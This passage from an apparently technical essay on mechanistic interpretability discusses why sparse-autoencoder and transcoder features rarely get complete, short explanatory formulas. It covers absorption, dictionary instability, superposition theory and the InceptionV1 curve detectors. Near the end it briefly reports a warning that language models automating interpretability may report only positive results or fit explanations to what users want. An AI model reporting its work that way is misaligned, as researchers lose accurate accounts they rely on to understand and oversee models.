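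Shabalin and Piotrowski also have preliminary evidence against connections that skip layers. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers tended to match individual MLP neurons less well. They suggest initializing an ordinary transcoder with the neurons' directions. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoder vector resembles a neuron's from 11% to 92%. The initialization makes the dictionary less arbitrary, but the resemblance comes largely from that starting point, so it isn't independent evidence that the transcoder uses the model's mechanism.

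An explanation can also use the model's original neurons, which avoids the risk that a transcoder computes the answer differently from the model. Arora and colleagues use a linear replacement only to calculate which neurons matter, then test those neurons in the original model. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores, but a circuit of that size is still far from a short formula.

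## Why complete explanations remain rare

Researchers have published dictionaries with tens of millions of features. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 dictionaries for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each has about 33,000 or 131,000 features, for a total of 21 million, a quarter of them in transcoders. The detailed case studies in the previous sections cover a few dozen features, and none of them gives a short formula that holds both on ordinary text and under intervention.

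### The size of the gap

Pearce and colleagues object that dictionary methods don't show how features are formed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from more than a dozen institutions, makes the same point. A dictionary splits up the activations that go into and come out of a mechanism, but not the mechanism itself. Describing the mechanism takes further analysis, which can be laborious, computationally intensive or dependent on the dataset. The two statements aren't independent, because Lee Sharkey is an author of both. But Liu and Deng (2026) made a similar complaint, that labels based on activating texts leave the computational roles of most features unexamined.

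Comparing a few dozen features with 21 million exaggerates the problem somewhat, because nobody needs to explain every feature by hand. If someone drew 30 features at random from a dictionary and found a good formula for each, we could be 95% confident that over 90% of the dictionary's features have one. Pearce's and Friedman's teams tested many features that they hadn't selected by hand, but neither team measured how well a formula predicts activations over all tokens.

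A convincing counterexample would be a short formula that accurately predicts a feature's activation on all tokens and under intervention. The feature would have to be new at its layer, not carried over from an earlier one, and the model could not be one designed to be interpretable.

Features that always respond to the same few tokens come closest to having a complete explanation. For such a feature in an early layer, a list of tokens with their weights might be a complete formula. So many of the simplest features may have complete explanations that no one has written down and tested.

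### Targets that depend on the dictionary

One possible reason for the gap is that the features are poor targets for explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes how a larger dictionary can split one feature into several. A feature for "bank" might become separate features for investment banks and river banks, which is an improvement, or a feature for the word "bank" in any context. Either way, the size of the dictionary determines which feature we have to explain.

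Absorption is a bigger obstacle to finding a short formula. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction s, and the word "short" has an additional direction t. Instead of using two features on "short", one for each direction, the SAE can use a single feature with decoder vector s + t and keep the general "starts with S" feature off. The general feature then means "starts with S, except for 'short'". If the dictionary absorbs 200 words like this, an accurate formula for the general feature needs 200 exceptions, which come from the SAE's sparsity penalty and not from anything the language model computes. If the general feature is instead an upstream input to the formula, the formula has to add the 200 words back.

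Retraining an SAE with a different random seed also changes its features. According to Barez and co-authors, often fewer than half stay the same, although frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable. If each feature independently had a 50% chance of reappearing, a target feature and ten upstream features would all reappear in one of every 2,048 runs on average.

An SAE's features also depend on its training data. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on chats have one.

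There may be no unique correct dictionary to find. For example, if three features are unit vectors in a plane at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°, the first and third add up to the second. An activation equal to the second could therefore come from one active feature or from two. An SAE trained for sparsity will activate only one, even if the model has activated two. Classical results guarantee that we can recover the original features when their directions overlap little, but feature directions in language models probably overlap a lot.

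Every encoder vector defines a fixed function of the model's activations, so a formula for the dictionary we have is still possible. It may not be short, though, and its length seems to depend on the choice of direction. For example, Pearce and colleagues' two-term formulas fitted much better when they had trained the SAE for longer.

They also studied the ten outputs of a handwritten-digit classifier, which are targets that don't come from a dictionary. The most important eigenvectors of separately trained networks had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. So explanations from weights can be short and stable when the task fixes the target. Recognising digits is much easier than predicting text, though, so this doesn't show that a better dictionary would give equally short formulas in a language model.

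### What theory says about superposition

Superposition is another proposed reason. Since it spreads each feature over many neurons, an accurate formula might need many small terms that nearly cancel.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how such a layer could work. It takes m binary features, only a few of them on at a time, and computes the AND of every pair. The obvious solution is one neuron per pair, computing ReLU(a + b − 1). Hänni's team instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two inputs in the subset are on. To get the AND of a and b, they average the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

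Suppose there are four such neurons, and each also reads two inputs that the other three don't. Neuron 1 reads a, b, c and d.

| Inputs that are on | Neuron 1 | Neurons 2, 3 and 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, c | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| c, d | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |

The exact formula has ten inputs, but "a AND b" is off by at most 0.25 in these cases. With 100 neurons instead of four, the error would be 0.01. So in this construction, superposition makes the mechanism hard to read, but a short formula is still nearly right.

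At the input with a and b on, the gradient is 1 for both a and b and 0.25 for each of the eight other inputs. A method that lists gradients or virtual weights would therefore show many small coefficients that a good formula can leave out. But the short formula fails if too many inputs are on. For example, when the eight other inputs are on and a and b are off, every neuron outputs 1, so the average is also 1.

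According to the paper, a layer needs only about m^(2/3) neurons to compute all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of m inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are in superposition. Those factors can be large, though. For inputs that aren't in superposition, the proof uses on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons, where ε is the largest permitted error. With 4,096 inputs, an ε of 0.1 and a constant factor of 1, this comes to 2.3 billion neurons, while one neuron per pair would take only 8.4 million. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results are asymptotic and cover only features that are on or off.

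We can provably read the AND of any pair of input features off a wide enough layer with random weights, using a suitable linear combination of its neurons. So if a feature in an MLP's output matches "a AND b", this alone doesn't show that training created a mechanism for it.

Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network computing a chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs, with inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition, needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ bits of parameters. They also construct a network that comes close to this lower bound. This means n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, although they can represent exponentially many. For 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants, the limit is around 10 million features, far more than the dictionaries for one layer usually contain.

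Hänni's layer computes every pair, so its weights don't have to record which pairs we want. That information is in the linear combinations that read out the answers, which aren't included in the neuron count. This is why the layer seems to need fewer neurons than this bound allows.

Adler and Shavit's bounds constrain the size of the whole network but imply little about the length of any single formula. Dividing m′ log m′ bits evenly among m′ features gives each feature log m′ bits, or about 20 bits if there are a million features. That is just enough to pick one item from a list of a million. Every target in their problem has a formula with only two inputs.

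It isn't clear whether trained networks compute in this way. Adler and Shavit report that later work found small trained networks using one of their techniques, in which each output has its own group of neurons and the groups overlap. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) concludes that another toy model probably doesn't compute this way. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) suggests that the loss function matters. Raising errors to the fourth power penalises occasional large errors much more than squaring them does, which could favour solutions that spread the error over many inputs.

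Superposition explains why formulas in terms of neurons are long. It is a weaker explanation for long formulas in terms of upstream features, unless those features are active at the same time more often than the theory assumes.

### Features with many causes

A feature may also have a long formula because many different things activate it. CircuitLens found separate groups of causes, and attention features have long lists of rules. Both results suggest this explanation, although a better method or dictionary might give shorter lists.

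We can roughly guess the length of a feature's formula by counting weights. One MLP in GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million, and its transcoder has 24,576 features, which leaves 192 weights per feature. If the features didn't share any weights and the layer used its whole capacity, their formulas would have about 192 coefficients on average. But features share neurons, some weights probably do little, and many formulas could be short while a few are very long. Still, a typical accurate formula could plausibly have dozens of terms.

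A long formula can have a short description if its coefficients follow a pattern. The best example of this comes from image recognition.

### What made curve detectors different

An early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that respond to curves at different orientations. *Curve Detectors* (2020) studies when these neurons fire. In the follow-up, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) explain how the network computes their activations, then build a network by hand on the same principles.

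Rohin Shah summarised this work in the Alignment Newsletter. Early edge filters combine into detectors for short line segments, which combine into detectors for lines and small curves, and those combine into detectors for larger curves. At each step, a neuron gets positive weights from the smaller shapes that lie along its own curve. One author used this account to set the weights of the artificial network without looking at the original weights. The artificial network has around 50,000 parameters, and its curve neurons respond to drawn curves of various radii and orientations much as the original neurons do.

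This is stronger evidence of understanding than most case studies of language models provide, because a mistaken account would probably not have produced working curve detectors. The explanation is still incomplete by the standards used here. The comparison uses drawn curves, and the artificial network works less well on colours and textures. Even the real neurons can respond very differently after a tiny change in a curve's orientation or radius, which a simple account of curve detection doesn't predict.

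Several conditions made the reconstruction possible:

| Curve detectors in InceptionV1 | SAE features in a language model |
|---|---|
| Only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers could follow every path | Often many layers from the tokens |
| Pre-activation is a linear function of the previous layer's neurons | An MLP and attention usually lie between one dictionary and the next |
| Each neuron appears to have a single purpose, so no dictionary is needed | The target depends on how someone trained the dictionary |
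| Researchers can draw curves of any orientation and radius | Most concepts can't be varied along a simple scale |
| Rotated copies of one circuit produce the whole family | Comparable symmetries are mostly unknown |

The symmetry mainly shortens the explanation. Shah reports that it reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50, which would take 50,000 parameters down to about 1,000. He asks what the equivalent in language would be, and the features for addition and for counting characters may be partial answers. In both cases, a family of features covers different values of the same quantity, and researchers could vary that quantity systematically in synthetic text. The explanations of these features are also two of the best so far for language models, which suggests that these conditions matter more than whether the model processes images or text.

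Liu and Deng's results support the point about distance from the input. In Llama 3.1 8B, they tested whether the tokens whose embeddings best match a feature's encoder vector form a coherent group. Many features in the first layers passed, but almost none did after the first third of the model. In those later layers, a formula written directly in terms of tokens would rarely be readable.

Curve detectors may be unusually intuitive, but the same approach also led to features that researchers hadn't expected to find. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen such neurons in the same network, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other.

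The work took a lot of time, however. Nick Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand just to establish when one curve neuron fires, before anyone explained its weights.

### Effort and incentives

Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, divide reverse engineering into two steps: understanding all the neurons, then understanding the weights that connect them. Research on SAEs replaces neurons with features, and most of it has stayed on the first step for practical reasons.

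Many uses of features don't require knowing how the model computes them. Researchers can search for features about a topic using only labels, and they can steer a model by adding a feature's decoder vector. Barez's team consider a supervised probe more direct than an SAE when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. The survey distinguishes "pragmatic" research, which aims at specific safety tasks, from "ambitious" research, which aims at complete understanding, and notes that ambitious research is expensive and sometimes intractable for the largest models.

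The usual measures of progress don't reward explaining how features are computed, either. "Llama Scope" evaluates its sparse autoencoders by how many features are active, how well they reconstruct activations, how much inserting the reconstructions harms the model's predictions, and how interpretable the features are. A sparse autoencoder can do well on all four even if nobody can explain how the model computes any of its features. The paper mentions circuit analysis only as another possible evaluation.

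Some researchers have also turned to parameter decomposition and weight-sparse models, which since 2025 have offered ways to study mechanisms without SAEs. This leaves fewer people working out how SAE features are computed, but it may be the right decision if those features are poor targets for explanation.

Labour is the most obvious obstacle, but it can't be the only reason why nobody in the studies described here tested complete formulas on even a small random sample of features. OpenAI's researchers spent about a day on each of their circuits in sparse models, which are easier to analyse than ordinary ones. At one feature a day and 250 working days a year, one person would need about 84,000 years for all the features in Llama Scope, but only six weeks for a random sample of 30. At one feature a week, the sample would take about seven months.

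Incentives can explain why there have been few attempts, but many of those attempts were also incomplete, even at Anthropic, where researchers had good tools and access to a commercial model. More people and time would produce more case studies, but many would probably still not give a complete formula.

AI systems could reduce the labour. They already label features on a large scale, and Barez and colleagues cite work from 2026 that also automates explanations of what circuits do. Barez and colleagues warn, however, that a system's mistakes can spread to everything it analyses, and that language models may report only positive results or adapt their explanations to what users seem to want. We also can't infer from a system's ability to run on many circuits how much expert time it saves on a single derivation, once the time to check its answer is included.

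Formulas should suit automation better than labels do, because a program can calculate a formula's error without another model to judge it. To prevent selective reporting, researchers could choose the features at random beforehand and hold out both the test texts and the planned interventions. In one study, though, automation didn't solve the problem by itself. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model write rules for individual weights, and most weights got no rule that passed, even in sparse models. More flexible rules might do better.

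### What better tools could change

Some obstacles come from choices that dictionary designers can change. For example, He and colleagues train TopK SAEs but then replace the competition between features with a fixed threshold, so a formula doesn't have to predict a cutoff that depends on the other features.

Unstable features may be partly avoidable too. Barez and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE and pushes the decoder vectors towards right angles with each other, which makes it easier to recover a unique set of features. But a formula would then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original. The dictionary also has to stay small or allow some overlap, because there can't be more vectors at exact right angles than the activations have dimensions.

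Other obstacles would remain even with a perfect dictionary and unlimited labour. Because of the softmax, a feature that depends on attention is sensitive to every competing token. If a feature has 40 separate causes, an accurate formula needs 40 terms unless the causes share a pattern or the model has already combined some of them into a more general upstream feature.

Memorised facts are probably the hardest case. A feature for Polish surnames can use common endings such as "kowski", but other names follow no such rule, and the model has to learn them one by one. A complete formula for the feature would have to include those names too, so it couldn't be short, though it might be easy to read.
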